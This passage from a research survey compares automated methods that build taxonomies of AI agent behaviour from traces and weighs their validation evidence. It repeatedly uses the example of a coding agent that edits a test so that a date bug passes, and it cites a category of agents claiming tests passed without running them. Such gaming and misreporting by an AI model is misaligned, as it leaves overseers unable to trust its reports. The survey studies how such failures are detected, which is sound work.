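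A codebook can also miss rare behaviors, even when it has properly reached saturation, because the traces given to the open coder may not contain them. With GPT-5-mini, a complete codebook took three to six batches, or roughly 90 to 180 traces, from collections of about 2,000. If a behavior occurs in one trace out of a hundred, the probability that 90 random traces contain no instance of it is $0.99^{90}$, or about 40%.

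After saturation, the theoretical coder reads the codebook and the manager's log, chooses a core category and arranges the others around it as conditions, strategies or consequences. It doesn't look at any more traces. Its instructions are to explain why the runs fail, so the resulting theory is about failure even though the categories also cover successful runs.

Generating a codebook with GPT-5-mini cost between $0.74 and $1.91. Lu and colleagues estimate that paying a person to code just one trace would cost $3.33, assuming eight minutes of work at $25 an hour. This is probably too low for long traces, since MAST, a taxonomy made by hand, took about 48 minutes of expert time per trace.

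### Induced codes inside fixed axes

AutoTraceGT starts with an empty codebook. AdaMAST, a system from several of the researchers behind MAST, starts with three headings. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, designed it to list the failures of one particular agent system, so that developers can use the list to improve that system. The three headings, or axes, correspond to the places where a developer could intervene:

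- **System-level:** failures that call for a repair to the software around the agents, such as a run that keeps going without making progress.
- **Role-specific:** failures of one agent's role, such as a coordinator that combines conflicting answers badly.
- **Domain-specific:** failures that call for more knowledge of the task, such as a physics derivation that violates a physical law.

AdaMAST uses the same axes for every system, but the codes under them differ. It produces the codes in eight steps. A language model first characterizes the domain and its common errors from a sample of traces, then identifies the agents' roles. A conventional program searches the traces for signals such as loops, refusals and tool errors. The next three steps each generate the codes for one axis. The last three remove duplicates, check names and placement, and look for overlaps and gaps.

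A typical draft needs 17 model calls before any repairs, far fewer than AutoTraceGT, which makes at least one call for every trace it codes. Across 203 taxonomies, the median draft began with 24 codes and ended with 20. In 15 cases, the final list was longer than the first, so the later steps can add codes as well as delete them.

Cemri and colleagues say that AdaMAST induces every code from the traces, but this is fair only for the role-specific axis. The model can't list the failures of a reviewer or a coordinator until it knows that the system has one, although the prompt does suggest a few common roles. For the other two axes, a model proposes likely system-level and domain-specific failures before it examines any individual trace for evidence of them. The pipeline then keeps only the proposals that the traces support.

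This is closer to testing a list of hypotheses than to open coding. The evidence requirement removes proposals that don't apply, but general proposals easily meet it. Almost any large collection of mathematics traces will contain an arithmetic error, so a model that looks for one will find it. The requirement also doesn't produce codes for behavior the model didn't anticipate, though the later search for gaps might.

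How much role-specific codes matter depends on the system. They make up 13 of the 25 codes for an agent team that solves programming problems. A simpler system that answers questions from TheoremQA, a benchmark of university-level mathematics, has none because its agents have no distinct roles. All 13 codes in its taxonomy belong to the two axes that start from a model's expectations.

As evidence that AdaMAST adapts, Cemri and colleagues compared its taxonomies for six domains by Jaccard similarity, the number of codes two lists share divided by the number of distinct codes across both. The average was 0.14, about what two lists of 20 codes would score if they shared 5 (5 / 35 ≈ 0.14). The researchers argue that if one fixed checklist were enough, the system would keep producing it.

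That argument works against a universal checklist, but it doesn't show that the codes came from the traces. A model given only the names of the six domains would presumably also write different domain-specific codes for each. The system-level codes are more informative, and they overlap much more, at 0.47 on average. The lists for a set of science questions and a simulated marketplace are identical. Both systems may fail in the same six general ways, or the model may have started with those six failures and then found examples in both. But the programming team and a reading-comprehension system share no system-level codes, so the traces must have some influence. A direct test would be to have the same model write a taxonomy from a description of each domain, without any traces, and count how many codes reappear.

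### The acceptance gate

Before an AdaMAST taxonomy is used, four model annotators apply it to traces that were not used to draft it. They annotate five traces per round for up to five rounds. Each annotator first looks for errors independently. The four then reconcile their lists, keep the errors that at least two of them support, and assign each error an axis and a code. They resolve disagreements in at most two rounds of discussion. They also build a shared collection of decision rules and examples.

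The taxonomy passes when Cohen's kappa, averaged over the six pairs of annotators, reaches 0.75 and a separate measure of coverage reaches 0.70. Otherwise, the system merges overlapping codes, adds codes for failures that had none, or relabels codes with unclear boundaries, and the annotators try again. This revision step is the most clearly bottom-up feature of AdaMAST, because an unexpected failure in a new trace can lead to a new code.

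The kappa threshold of 0.75 is less strict than it sounds because Cemri and colleagues measure agreement on broad failure areas. Two annotators can apparently choose different codes and still agree, as long as both codes belong to the same area. The annotators also work from a common list of errors and shared rules, which should make agreement easier than it would be for two human coders who had never spoken to each other. Cemri and colleagues state that meeting the threshold shows only that annotators can apply a taxonomy consistently, not that its codes are correct. They use human experts to check correctness.

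### Assigning millions of steps

AutoTraceGT and AdaMAST both need a language model to read traces, which becomes expensive for a company whose agents produce millions of steps. Dar built Taxi for this situation. It arranges categories in a tree and offers three routes for assigning a step to a category. The table compares these routes with an ordinary generative language model, using Dar's own grades for cost.

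| Route | What defines a category | Cost per step | After a change to the categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Closeness to a cluster's center | Low, paid once | Cheap to reassign |
| Text pattern | Exact wording | None | Cheap to reassign |
| Decision model | A written definition | Medium | Run the model again |
| Generative model | A written definition | High | Run the model again |

A decision model is a recent kind of model that takes a question with a set of possible answers and returns a choice with a probability, instead of writing text. In Taxi, the answers are the category definitions plus "None of these", and a step stays unassigned at that level if the model isn't confident enough. In one analysis, Taxi made 11,760 such calls in less than five minutes. GPT-4o-mini needed 0.85 seconds per step in Step-Tagging, so it would take almost three hours to process the same number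 of steps one at a time, though Taxi presumably ran many calls at once.

A tree can combine the methods. For example, without any model calls, a text pattern can pick out all steps that use the search tool, and the decision model then sorts only those steps.

The method also affects the kind of categories that result. Dar built two trees for the same 87,140 steps, taken from runs in which four models judged security warnings. The first used only text patterns to divide the steps by tool and by what the agent wrote it was doing, such as tracing data through the program or recovering from an error. The second also started with the tool, but then clustered embeddings. Its clusters grouped steps by what the code was about, such as web forms, database queries or redirects, and did little to separate them by what the agent was doing with the code.

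This is fairly strong evidence that clustering raw steps by embedding groups them by topic before strategy, at least when the agents all do the same kind of job on different material. Text patterns have the opposite weakness, because they match the agent's wording regardless of what the sentence means. Dar notes that a pattern for claims that input is "sanitized", or cleaned of dangerous characters, also matches a sentence explaining that the cleaning function doesn't prevent the attack.

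The coding agent's tampering with a test to hide a date bug would be hard to categorize by any of the three routes. A pattern for edits to test files would match the tampering, but it would also match every honest correction of a test. An embedding would probably place the step near other code that handles dates. A decision model could apply a definition such as "changes a test so that wrong output passes". But when Taxi sorts steps into categories, the decision model receives only the action text of one step, which doesn't show that the new date is wrong. It would also need the earlier steps to determine that.

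To create the categories in the simplest version, Taxi clusters all the steps, and a language model names each cluster from a few examples without seeing the other clusters. In a more careful version, a coding agent treats each clustering as a proposal. It reads steps from the center of a cluster and from its edge, where misfits tend to be, then splits and merges categories and names them as a set. The agent has no score to maximize, so the result depends on its judgment and on Dar's written instructions.

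In an experimental third version, the decision model controls the process. After each batch of steps, it answers questions such as whether a category mixes several behaviors or whether the unassigned steps have something in common. A generative model writes a new definition only when the answers indicate that one is needed. Dar used this method to build a taxonomy of small mistakes. The decision model scored 11,760 steps, and the method produced 28 categories from the 594 steps (about 5%) that looked most like mistakes. Some of these categories cover conclusions drawn from failed lookups. For these scores, the model's input did include the earlier calls and their results. The method drops any category whose share of the steps falls below a set minimum, so it can miss rare behavior, as many of the other systems can.

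### An alphabet for agent behavior

All the systems so far produce lists or trees of categories. ATLAS, by Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, uses categories as raw material for a model of how an agent moves from one step to the next. (An earlier abstract of *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* used the name ATLAS for what is now AdaMAST, but the two systems are unrelated.)

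The method that learns this model is called automata learning, and it needs sequences of symbols from a small alphabet. Raw commands won't do, because agents hardly ever type exactly the same thing. One run may contain a command to test a single file and another a command to test the whole project, and the algorithm would treat them as two unrelated symbols. A language model therefore creates the alphabet in three stages:

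1. It reads steps from all the runs and proposes a label for each action, with an optional target in parentheses, and a label for each result that combines its value with what it concerns.
2. It receives the full list of labels and merges those that mean the same thing.
3. It goes through each run again and assigns every step a pair of labels from the shortened list, one for the action and one for the result.

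In this notation, the date-fixing agent's steps might become "edit (program)", "run (tests)" and "edit (test)", with results such as "failure" or "success". Labeling the results separately shows that the agent ran the tests twice in the same way and got different outcomes. A single label per step would either hide the different outcomes or put the two runs in unrelated categories.

The Alergia algorithm then arranges the labeled runs in a tree and merges points from which the runs tend to continue in similar ways. The result is a Markov chain, a diagram of states with a probability for each transition between them. It can show, for instance, how often a failed test leads to another edit and how often the agent gives up.

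The second stage deserves the most scrutiny. If the model merges "edit (test)" with "edit (program)" because both are edits, the tampering disappears from the alphabet and Alergia cannot recover it. If the model merges too few labels, the runs share so few symbols that Alergia has little to combine. The hand-merged labels in Step-Tagging have the same problem, but here a language model does the merging and works only from a list of labels. AutoTraceGT's manager, by contrast, has a definition for each category and logs its reasons.

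Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that only the first stage needs a powerful model, since the third stage is ordinary classification. In their tests, the same model acted as the agent, proposed the labels and assigned them. An independent model would have been a better choice for labeling, because a model's labels for its own behavior may well be flattering or conventional.

### Coding papers instead of traces

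*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents Act-ONOMY, a taxonomy that people and a language model built together. They started from an existing theory and revised it based on the data, which were sentences from research papers in which researchers describe what their agents do. Act-ONOMY is the only taxonomy in this group whose data were not traces.

A language model extracted 780 such sentences from 35 papers. The team set aside 7 papers for testing and discarded 8 as off-topic, which left 565 sentences from 20 papers. The first codebook came from CoALA, a framework that describes language agents in terms borrowed from cognitive science, such as planning, retrieval and learning. For each sentence, the language model either chose an existing code or suggested a new one, with a quotation as evidence. Six co-authors divided the papers among themselves to review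 the suggestions. They could accept a suggestion, rename it, propose something else or discard the sentence.

The number of top-level actions rose from 6 to 13 during this process and then fell to 10, as the team merged and reorganized codes over several rounds of discussion. The final version has 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 narrower categories, called leaves. Some of these changes came from trying to use the codebook. Two authors coded 30 test sentences and found that several definitions were ambiguous. They discussed the first 15 as a warm-up. On the second 15, their kappa before discussion was only 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for sub-actions. They went over the unclear cases for about an hour and a half and wrote rules for them. They then coded 20 new sentences without conferring, unlike AdaMAST's annotators, and their kappa rose to 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions.

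The theory still influences the categories. Some sub-actions have no supporting sentence, but the team kept them because CoALA or related theory suggests they exist. "Learning" and "reflecting" remain separate actions even though, as Gao and colleagues point out, the papers often use the words interchangeably. The leaves are more inductive, but there is little evidence for each one. The final codebook cites 158 descriptions for 120 leaves, about 1.3 each. The leaf for overriding another agent's decision is based on a sentence about a human clinician who overrules an AI system.

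Another difficulty is that papers tend to describe what agents are supposed to do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and add that papers may omit low-level behavior that appears only in traces. A developer might well write that an agent "validates its changes against the test suite", which would be accurate for the date-fixing agent but would leave out the problem.

Users can extend Act-ONOMY to cover such behavior later. When a language model applies the codebook to a trace and finds no suitable category, it proposes a new one, which a user can add to a local copy or submit for the next public version. But this works only if the model detects that no existing category fits. The codebook has 120 leaf categories, including several for planning and carrying out checks, so the model could easily label the tampered test as ordinary verification.

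## Comparison with human judgments and human taxonomies

When people and a language model code the same traces separately, the categories they share probably describe real patterns in the traces. The model's other categories are harder to judge, because each could be a real pattern that people missed or a mistake by the model.

### AutoTraceGT against an expert taxonomy

Lu and colleagues tested AutoTraceGT, their automated version of grounded theory, on traces of failed runs that experts had already coded. The runs came from the benchmark that accompanies *AgentDebug*, whose taxonomy sorts agent failures by whether they arise in memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. They included 100 runs on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), 50 on GAIA and 50 on WebShop (a simulated online store). Each run came with an expert's written explanation of what went wrong.

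AutoTraceGT coded these runs with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 then compared pairs of descriptions, one from each list, and decided whether they described the same failure. Its main test was whether a fix for one would also fix the other. A general pattern could match a specific instance of it, unless the pattern was a category covering many unrelated failures.

Recall is the share of expert categories that have a match in the induced codebook. Precision is the share of induced categories that have a match in the expert list. A third measure is the share of runs in which some induced category covers the expert's explanation.

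| Measure | ALFWorld | GAIA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert categories | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| Induced categories | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Recall | 75.0% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Precision | 60.0% | 63.2% | 88.9% |
| Explanations covered | 82.4% | 58.0% | 87.9% |

These percentages don't quite match the category counts. 75% of 15 expert categories would be 11.25 categories, and both GAIA percentages fit a total of 19, but neither list has 19 categories. Lu and colleagues give no formula that would explain this, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

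Recovering about three quarters or more of an expert list is still a good result. The main weakness is on GAIA, where in 42% of the runs no induced category covers the expert's explanation. Recall doesn't reflect this because it weights rare and common categories equally.

GAIA may also have had too few traces. AutoTraceGT stops coding after two consecutive batches add little to the codebook. The first batch can't count because the codebook starts empty, so coding takes at least three batches. Lu and colleagues report a batch size of 30 for their main results, and 50 runs don't fill even two such batches. If they used that size here, the GAIA and WebShop traces ran out before the codebooks could meet the stopping rule for saturation.

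A much simpler method also does fairly well. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini as many traces as would fit into a single prompt and asked for a codebook in one pass. Recall was 60.0% on ALFWorld, 54.5% on GAIA and 63.6% on WebShop. On ALFWorld, AutoTraceGT had higher recall but produced twice as many categories (20 instead of 10) and had lower precision (60% instead of 70%), so part of the gain may come from the longer list. On the other two benchmarks, AutoTraceGT was better on every measure. The comparison lacks a codebook that GPT-5-mini wrote without seeing any traces, which matters because a model trained on text about agent failures could probably produce some of the expert categories anyway.

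Lu and colleagues also report that AutoTraceGT produced the same theory of failure as the experts. *AgentDebug* describes cascades, in which one early error spreads through later decisions. AutoTraceGT's central concepts were "feedback-decoupled control" on ALFWorld and "ritualized non-diagnostic search" on WebShop, which both describe agents that no longer learn from the results of their actions. The match seems overstated, because an agent that misreads the question at the start can spread that error through the whole run while paying close attention to every result. Also, nobody compared the theories blind.

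### Discovery or error?

Low precision is an ambiguous sign of quality here. If 8 of 20 induced categories have no match in the expert list, precision is 60% whether those eight are real failures that the experts missed or ones that GPT-5-mini made up.

Lu and colleagues asked two graduate students with backgrounds in AI to review all 17 unmatched categories: 7 from ALFWorld, 8 from GAIA and 2 from WebShop. The students read the definitions, excerpts from the traces with their surrounding context, and AutoTraceGT's memos. They judged every category to be a valid behavior and agreed that 14 were related to failure. The other three described behavior that tends to accompany failure but isn't a failure in itself.

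This is decent evidence that AutoTraceGT doesn't invent categories. But the memos contain the system's own arguments for its categories, so the students were not judging the traces independently. The set also contained no deliberately false categories, so we can't tell whether the students would have rejected one.

Whether a category counts as new depends on GPT-5's matching, which was rather strict. The students were not asked to judge this. In a separate check, the same students labeled 100 pairs of categories, about half of which GPT-5 had matched. They agreed with each other on 87 pairs (a kappa of 0.74). Among those 87, they overturned seven of GPT-5's non-matches but only one of its matches.

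Even a small error rate matters, because a category counts as unmatched only if GPT-5 rejects it against every expert category, which takes 15 rejections on ALFWorld. If GPT-5 wrongly rejected 3% of pairs, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong rejection would be $1-0.97^{15}$, or about 37%. Some of the 17 "new" categories are therefore probably expert categories under different names. Recall may also be somewhat higher than reported for the same reason.

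The rule against broad categories has a similar effect. If AutoTraceGT has several small categories where the experts have one large one, the small ones can all count as unmatched. They may be useful, but they subdivide something the experts had already noticed.

### The claimed discoveries

Lu and colleagues single out one unmatched category from each benchmark.

On GAIA, AutoTraceGT has a category called "signaled-but-unrealized shifts", in which the agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before. The AutoTraceGT paper argues that the expert taxonomy can't express this failure, because each expert label covers either planning or action and the failure lies between them. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the category is new to that taxonomy, and the kind of failure isn't new. MAST already included agents that act against their own stated reasoning. *Diagnosing with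 Insights* (2026) has "Action Mismatch", and the 88 categories in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) include actions that don't implement the agent's own correct intention. AutoTraceGT's category is useful but narrower, since it covers only changes of plan.

The ALFWorld example is "noncompliant inaction", in which the agent has to choose a permitted action but chooses none. The expert list had categories for invalid and impossible actions, which both apply only when the agent tries something. Other taxonomies include similar failures, but in agents that still take some actions. *AgentRx* (2026) counts skipped steps as a failure to follow instructions or a plan, and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes agents that explore a database but never run the critical query.

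The distinction may be new, but it is small. Showing the agent its permitted actions again might fix both a missing action and an invalid one, which would make them the same failure by GPT-5's own test. The word "refusing" in the definition also implies that the agent has a motive for not acting, but an empty turn could just as well mean that the reply was cut off or that the software couldn't read it.

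On WebShop, the category is "mode oscillation without synthesis". The agent rapidly switches between paging through results and resetting the search, without using what it has seen to try something different. The experts had put this behavior under "inefficient plan" rather than naming it separately. The finer category is probably more useful to a developer, because a program that checks for the same action twice in a row would catch a simple loop but miss an agent that alternates between two actions.

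The log shows the switching, but "without synthesis" is an interpretation, since the agent may have learned from each page that the product wasn't there. *TraceDance* (2026) shows one way to limit such interpretations. Language models extracted undesirable behaviors from 20,000 recorded agent sessions and grouped them. The researchers then kept only recurring behaviors that they could locate in observable events, and reviewed each definition together with the instances retrieved with it. One of the 28 resulting categories is claiming that tests passed when the agent had not run any, which a reader can check in the log without guessing what the agent was thinking.

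### Molecules and Python functions

LOT, which lists differences between the traces of two models, produced more surprising examples. One is that the text-only models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B "visualize" molecules. Chen and colleagues read the traces with this label and found that the models were converting a compound's systematic name into a structural formula, which shows the chemical bonds more explicitly.

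Writing out the formula is a real behavior, and it is a problem-solving method, not just a habit of wording, because the formula shows information that is hard to see in the name. The label is less accurate because it suggests a mental picture, and a line of text is not evidence of one. A chemistry teacher would call this "writing out the structure," and students do it all the time. Someone who read a few dozen chemistry traces would probably have added it to a fixed list of behaviors.

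Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning's use of Python on mathematics problems is harder to predict. On a question involving the proper divisors of 284, Qwen3-8B worked them out directly. Seed-Coder wrote pseudocode, turned it into a Python function and simulated running the function in its reasoning, because it could not execute code. It sometimes did this even when the question contained no code.

Anyone can confirm that Seed-Coder wrote code by searching the traces for function definitions. It is debatable whether this is a different strategy, because both models relied on the same mathematical idea and Seed-Coder's code could be little more than an unusual notation. The simulated run favors treating it as one, because it makes the model work through the steps of a program instead of taking shortcuts.

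Chen and colleagues suggest that the habit carried over from Seed-Coder's reasoning training, which used only programming tasks. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons can't establish which difference is responsible.

These two findings, along with LOT's finding that Phi-4-reasoning-plus repeatedly checks the format of its answer, are the strongest evidence for induction among the claimed discoveries. They are specific, easy to verify and absent from the fixed list of four behaviors that Chen and colleagues used as a baseline for LOT. But a list of four leaves out a great deal, so absence from it is weak evidence of originality. AutoTraceGT's categories were compared with expert lists of 10 to 15, and they look less original next to a list of 88.

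### AdaMAST and the expert labels in TRAIL

Another approach is to compare how well two lists of categories reproduce experts' judgments. *TRAIL* (2025) contains a handmade taxonomy of agent errors in three areas: reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. Four software engineers used its 20 categories to annotate 117 traces of agents working on GAIA questions. Cemri and colleagues used AdaMAST to induce 29 codes from these traces without giving it the engineers' labels.

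Four language models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then annotated the traces with each list, using the same prompts. Their agreement with the experts was higher with the induced codes (a kappa of 0.682) than with TRAIL's own categories (0.516).

This is surprising, because the experts had used TRAIL's handmade categories, which should have given those categories the advantage. The induced codes may be easier for a model to apply because they are more concrete. For example, "Temporal Anchor Mismatch" refers to a mistake about dates or times, while the corresponding TRAIL category, "Incorrect Problem Identification", could apply to almost any mistake.

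However, both figures measure agreement only on the three broad areas, because the lists share no labels. If an agent misread a tool's output and the models decided that the agent had invented it, this would count as agreement, since TRAIL treats both as reasoning errors. For the 20 individual categories, kappa was only about 0.34, even after the models had cited evidence and discussed their labels.

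The figures also depend on how the four models' answers are combined. Kappa is 0.682 when a failure counts if any one model reports it, but falls to 0.500 when two models must report it and to 0.307 when three must. Cemri and colleagues give only one figure for the handmade list, so its disadvantage might shrink or disappear under a stricter rule. A list of 29 codes also gives each model more chances to report a failure than a list of 20 does, which could help when a single report is enough. With cited evidence, a round of discussion and a requirement that two models agree, the induced codes reached 0.725, but the handmade list was not tested under those conditions.

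After the discussion, the models agreed with each other much more than with the experts. On individual categories, kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.587 to 0.794, while each model's agreement with the experts was between 0.301 and 0.334. The discussion explains some of the gap, because it is meant to bring the models closer together. Even so, four models can evidently agree on a reading of a trace that people don't share, and agreement among models is the main evidence for many induced codebooks.

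The induced codes mostly add detail rather than new kinds of failure. Cemri and colleagues had a language model match each code to the closest TRAIL category, and 28 of the 29 had a clear counterpart. At least 22 of them fall under just five TRAIL categories. The other six can match at most six more, so at least nine of TRAIL's 20 categories are not the closest match for any induced code. Some of those failures may hardly occur in these traces, but the induced list is still more detailed than TRAIL's in some places and less complete in others. A developer who wants to repair this particular system may well prefer it, but the handmade list is a better starting point for learning everything that can go wrong with an agent.

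### Asking people whether the analysis is reasonable

For the CoT Encyclopedia, which reduced thousands of proposed contrasts to six, Lee, Kim and colleagues asked people directly. They sampled 100 model responses and gave 25 to each of four annotators. The annotators answered four yes-or-no questions about each response:

- Are the detailed criteria that the language model proposed plausible?
- Do the high-level criteria sensibly summarize them?
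- Is an analysis of the response in terms of the four fixed behaviors relevant and reasonable?
- Is an analysis in terms of the high-level criteria relevant and reasonable?

Between 92 and 97% of answers to the three questions about the induced criteria were positive, compared with 51% for the question about the fixed behaviors. With 100 responses, a gap that large can't be due to chance.

The gap may still have little to do with accuracy. An analysis based on fixed behaviors records whether each one is present. If a response to a chemistry question contains no backward chaining, reporting its absence is correct but not very relevant, and an annotator could reasonably answer no. The CoT Encyclopedia always describes traits the response has, because it assigns every response one side of each contrast. A typical report describes a response as having a bottom-up style with data-driven verification,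 which sounds informative but is vague enough to fit many responses.

Psychologists know this problem from personality descriptions, which people tend to accept as accurate even when everyone has received the same one. Checking such a report properly is also a lot of work, because the models could write up to 32,768 tokens per response (very roughly 25,000 words), and an annotator would have to follow most of the argument to decide whether it was really bottom-up. Deciding whether the report sounds like a sensible description of a worked answer is much easier.

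For the coding agent that edited a test to hide its date bug, a plausible summary is "The agent tests its changes and confirms the fix before finishing." An annotator who skimmed the trace would see the agent run the tests and the tests pass, and would probably call the summary reasonable.

Only one person rated each response, so the ratings can't be used to measure agreement between annotators. Lee, Kim and colleagues also describe no control in which annotators received a wrong analysis, though one would have been easy to add. They could have given some annotators the report for a different response, or a report with its labels reversed so that "bottom-up" became "top-down". If annotators accepted 95% of the real reports and 20% of the false ones, the ratings would be good evidence of accuracy, but if they accepted 85% of the false ones, the ratings would mostly be evidence that GPT-4o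 writes convincing reports.

### A test with planted behaviors

A stronger test would use traces in which researchers have planted a behavior. They could instruct an agent to do something odd but harmless in 5% of its runs, such as rereading the task description after every second failed tool call. They would then delete the instruction from the traces, mix these runs with ordinary ones and give them all to a pipeline whose operators didn't know what to expect. Because the researchers would know which runs had the instruction, they could measure how often the pipeline produces a category for the behavior and whether the annotator model assigns it to the right runs.

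A sample of 90 traces would contain four or five planted runs on average, and at least one with a probability of about 99%. If no category for the planted behavior appeared, the open coder probably overlooked it or a later stage merged it into a broader category. Saved intermediate results, such as AutoTraceGT's log of merges, would show which. Running the same pipeline on traces with nothing planted would show whether it proposes the category anyway.

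The test could also show whether categories capture the agent's methods or only its wording. In some runs, the agent would reread the task without mentioning it. In others, it would write "let me reread the task" and then do something else. A category for rereading should include the first group and exclude the second. A pipeline that matches phrases, as ReasonOps does with the openings of sentences, would presumably misclassify both.

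Planted behaviors are limited to those someone thought of, so a pipeline could find all of them and still miss behaviors nobody imagined. Failure would be more informative, because a pipeline that misses a conspicuous habit that appears in one run out of twenty is unlikely to detect a subtle one.

None of the comparisons with human lists, labels or ratings used planted behaviors. LOT does have a known answer, which is the model that wrote each trace, but a classifier could identify the model from its wording alone.

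## Classification tests and the problem of style

Several groups defend their categories with a prediction test. They label traces with the categories, give only the labels to a statistical classifier, and measure how well it predicts something else about each trace, usually which language model wrote it or whether the answer was correct. Arbitrary categories should fail this test, but categories that only capture verbal tics could pass it.

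### Telling models apart

Chen and colleagues tested LOT, which lists differences between two models, on 24,444 traces from 12 models across five benchmarks in science, mathematics and code. Each test involved two models, so guessing would be right half the time. When the models differed substantially in size, base model or specialty, the classifier correctly identified the source model for 80 to 100% of the held-out traces. For comparisons of Qwen3-32B with smaller models in the same family, accuracy was lower the closer the two models were in size.

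Chen and colleagues repeated these size comparisons with the four fixed behaviors of Gandhi and colleagues. LOT was more accurate by 11.7 percentage points on average. On MATH-500, however, the fixed behaviors did about as well as LOT at telling the 4B, 8B and 14B models from the largest one, perhaps because Gandhi and colleagues chose those behaviors with mathematical problem solving in mind.

Part of LOT's lead probably comes from having more categories. In five runs on one pair of models, it produced an average of 18 features tailored to that pair. A longer, tailored list should score higher even if its categories are no deeper.

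Accuracy also depends on whether the classifier sees which behaviors occur or how often each occurs. Chen and colleagues report results for both versions, comparing AceReason-Nemotron-14B with five other models on the five benchmarks. Averaging the 25 results for each version gives the following accuracies.

| Record of each trace | Four fixed behaviors | LOT's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Which behaviors occur | 60% | 72% |
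| How often each occurs | 77% | 85% |

Counting the fixed behaviors works better than noting which induced ones occur. Much of the difference between these models is therefore in how often they do familiar things, which weakens the case that LOT succeeds by finding unfamiliar strategies. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that on the harder benchmarks, models may share strategies and differ in how often they use them. Some of the underlying results are also shaky. The AIME test set has only 15 questions, so a 13-point lead there amounts to two questions.

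For the CoT Encyclopedia, Lee, Kim and colleagues compared three models' scores on each category using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Their six induced contrasts gave values up to 0.4, and the four fixed behaviors gave about 0.1. For a label with two options, 0.4 corresponds to roughly 60% of one model's responses being "bottom-up" against 40% of another's, and 0.1 to 52.5% against 47.5%.

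This comparison favors the induced contrasts in several ways. GPT-4o derived them from the same responses later used to compare the models, so some may reflect chance features of that sample. This effect may be small, because GPT-4o described each response separately and wasn't looking for differences between models, but testing on new questions would have removed the doubt. Also, 0.4 is a maximum, while 0.1 is a typical value. Lee, Kim and colleagues also recorded only whether each fixed behavior was present. A long reasoning trace nearly always contains some verification, and in LOT's results the fixed list scored 17 points lower with presence than with frequency.

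Lee, Queen and Zou set a harder task for ReasonOps, which groups the opening words of sentences into seven "operators". Their classifier had to identify which of 12 models wrote a trace. It was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. They also report an AUC of 0.987. For a given model, the AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random trace by that model above a random trace by another, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

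### "Wait" and "hmm"

Suppose two models each multiply 17 by 24, get 408, and then multiply again to make sure. Model A introduces the second calculation with "Wait, let me check", and model B with "Hmm, let me check". If they do this on every problem, a classifier that looks for the word "wait" will separate them perfectly, even though their methods are identical.

LOT could stop searching once it had listed this habit. Its taxonomy would then be 100% accurate but contain nothing about how either model solves problems.

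ReasonOps would make the problem harder to notice. It puts "wait" under Backtracking and "hmm" under Qualifying, so it would probably report that A backtracks while B raises complications. A reader who saw only the operator names would have no reason to suspect that A and B differed by only one word.

Real models do differ in this way. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) found that simple features of vocabulary and syntax are generally unique to a model family. Further training can change these features. When Lee, Kim and colleagues trained 7B models on mathematics questions, the models trained on free-form questions later wrote "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 times for those trained on multiple-choice versions. The models trained on free-form questions also wrote longer answers and seem to have changed their strategies, so the difference in word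 count is not purely stylistic. But a classifier that relies on "wait" would distinguish the two groups equally well whether or not their strategies had changed.

The ReasonOps score of 0.987 is especially open to this objection. The classifier received 117 features of the operators, such as their frequency and order, plus 8,000 features of the words in the sentence openings. Lee, Queen and Zou report no identity score for the 117 operator features alone, so we don't know how well the operators themselves distinguish models.

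Indirect evidence suggests that the classifier relies heavily on the phrases. According to Lee, Queen and Zou, the Qwen models use the operators in almost identical proportions, yet the AUC is at least 0.967 for every model in the study. The classifier most often confuses two models that learned from the traces of DeepSeek-R1, attributing 41% of the Llama-based model's traces to the Qwen-based one. We would expect this confusion whether the classifier detects style or methods, because a model that learns by imitating another's traces picks up both.

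A score computed without the 8,000 phrase features would help but would not be conclusive, because the operators are themselves groups of phrases, and A and B would still get different labels for the same calculation.

The test with language-model judges also does not rule out that the operators differ only in wording. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted 350 held-out segments into the seven operators with 70 to 76% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. But each judge had a list of the 12 most typical openings for every operator and could often match a segment's first words to the list. The result shows that the groups are recognizable, but they may not correspond to distinct kinds of reasoning.

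Lee, Queen and Zou ran one check that went beyond the opening phrase. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 85.4% of "backtracking" segments on GPQA as re-checking a local detail and only 1.6% as changing the strategy. In the same check on 192 Hypothesizing segments, it classified 80.2% as local and 1.6% (three segments) as changing the strategy. The two distributions were statistically indistinguishable.

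So two operators with quite different names mostly do work of the same scope, which is uncomfortably close to the example of "wait" and "hmm". The check is limited because it relies on a single judge and counts remarks in which the model merely confirms what it has just said as local re-checks. Still, a high Backtracking count is almost certainly not a sign of frequent changes of strategy.

### Rewriting before classifying

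One way to control for style is to rewrite all the texts in the same voice and then try again to identify which model produced each one. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tried this on ordinary model outputs rather than reasoning traces. The table gives their classifier's accuracy for three groups of models.

| Rewriting | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
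| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

Classification was nearly as accurate on paraphrased and translated texts as on the originals, so the models' exact English vocabulary can't be the main clue. Summarizing the texts reduced accuracy much more. Sun and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to high-level differences in meaning between the models' responses.

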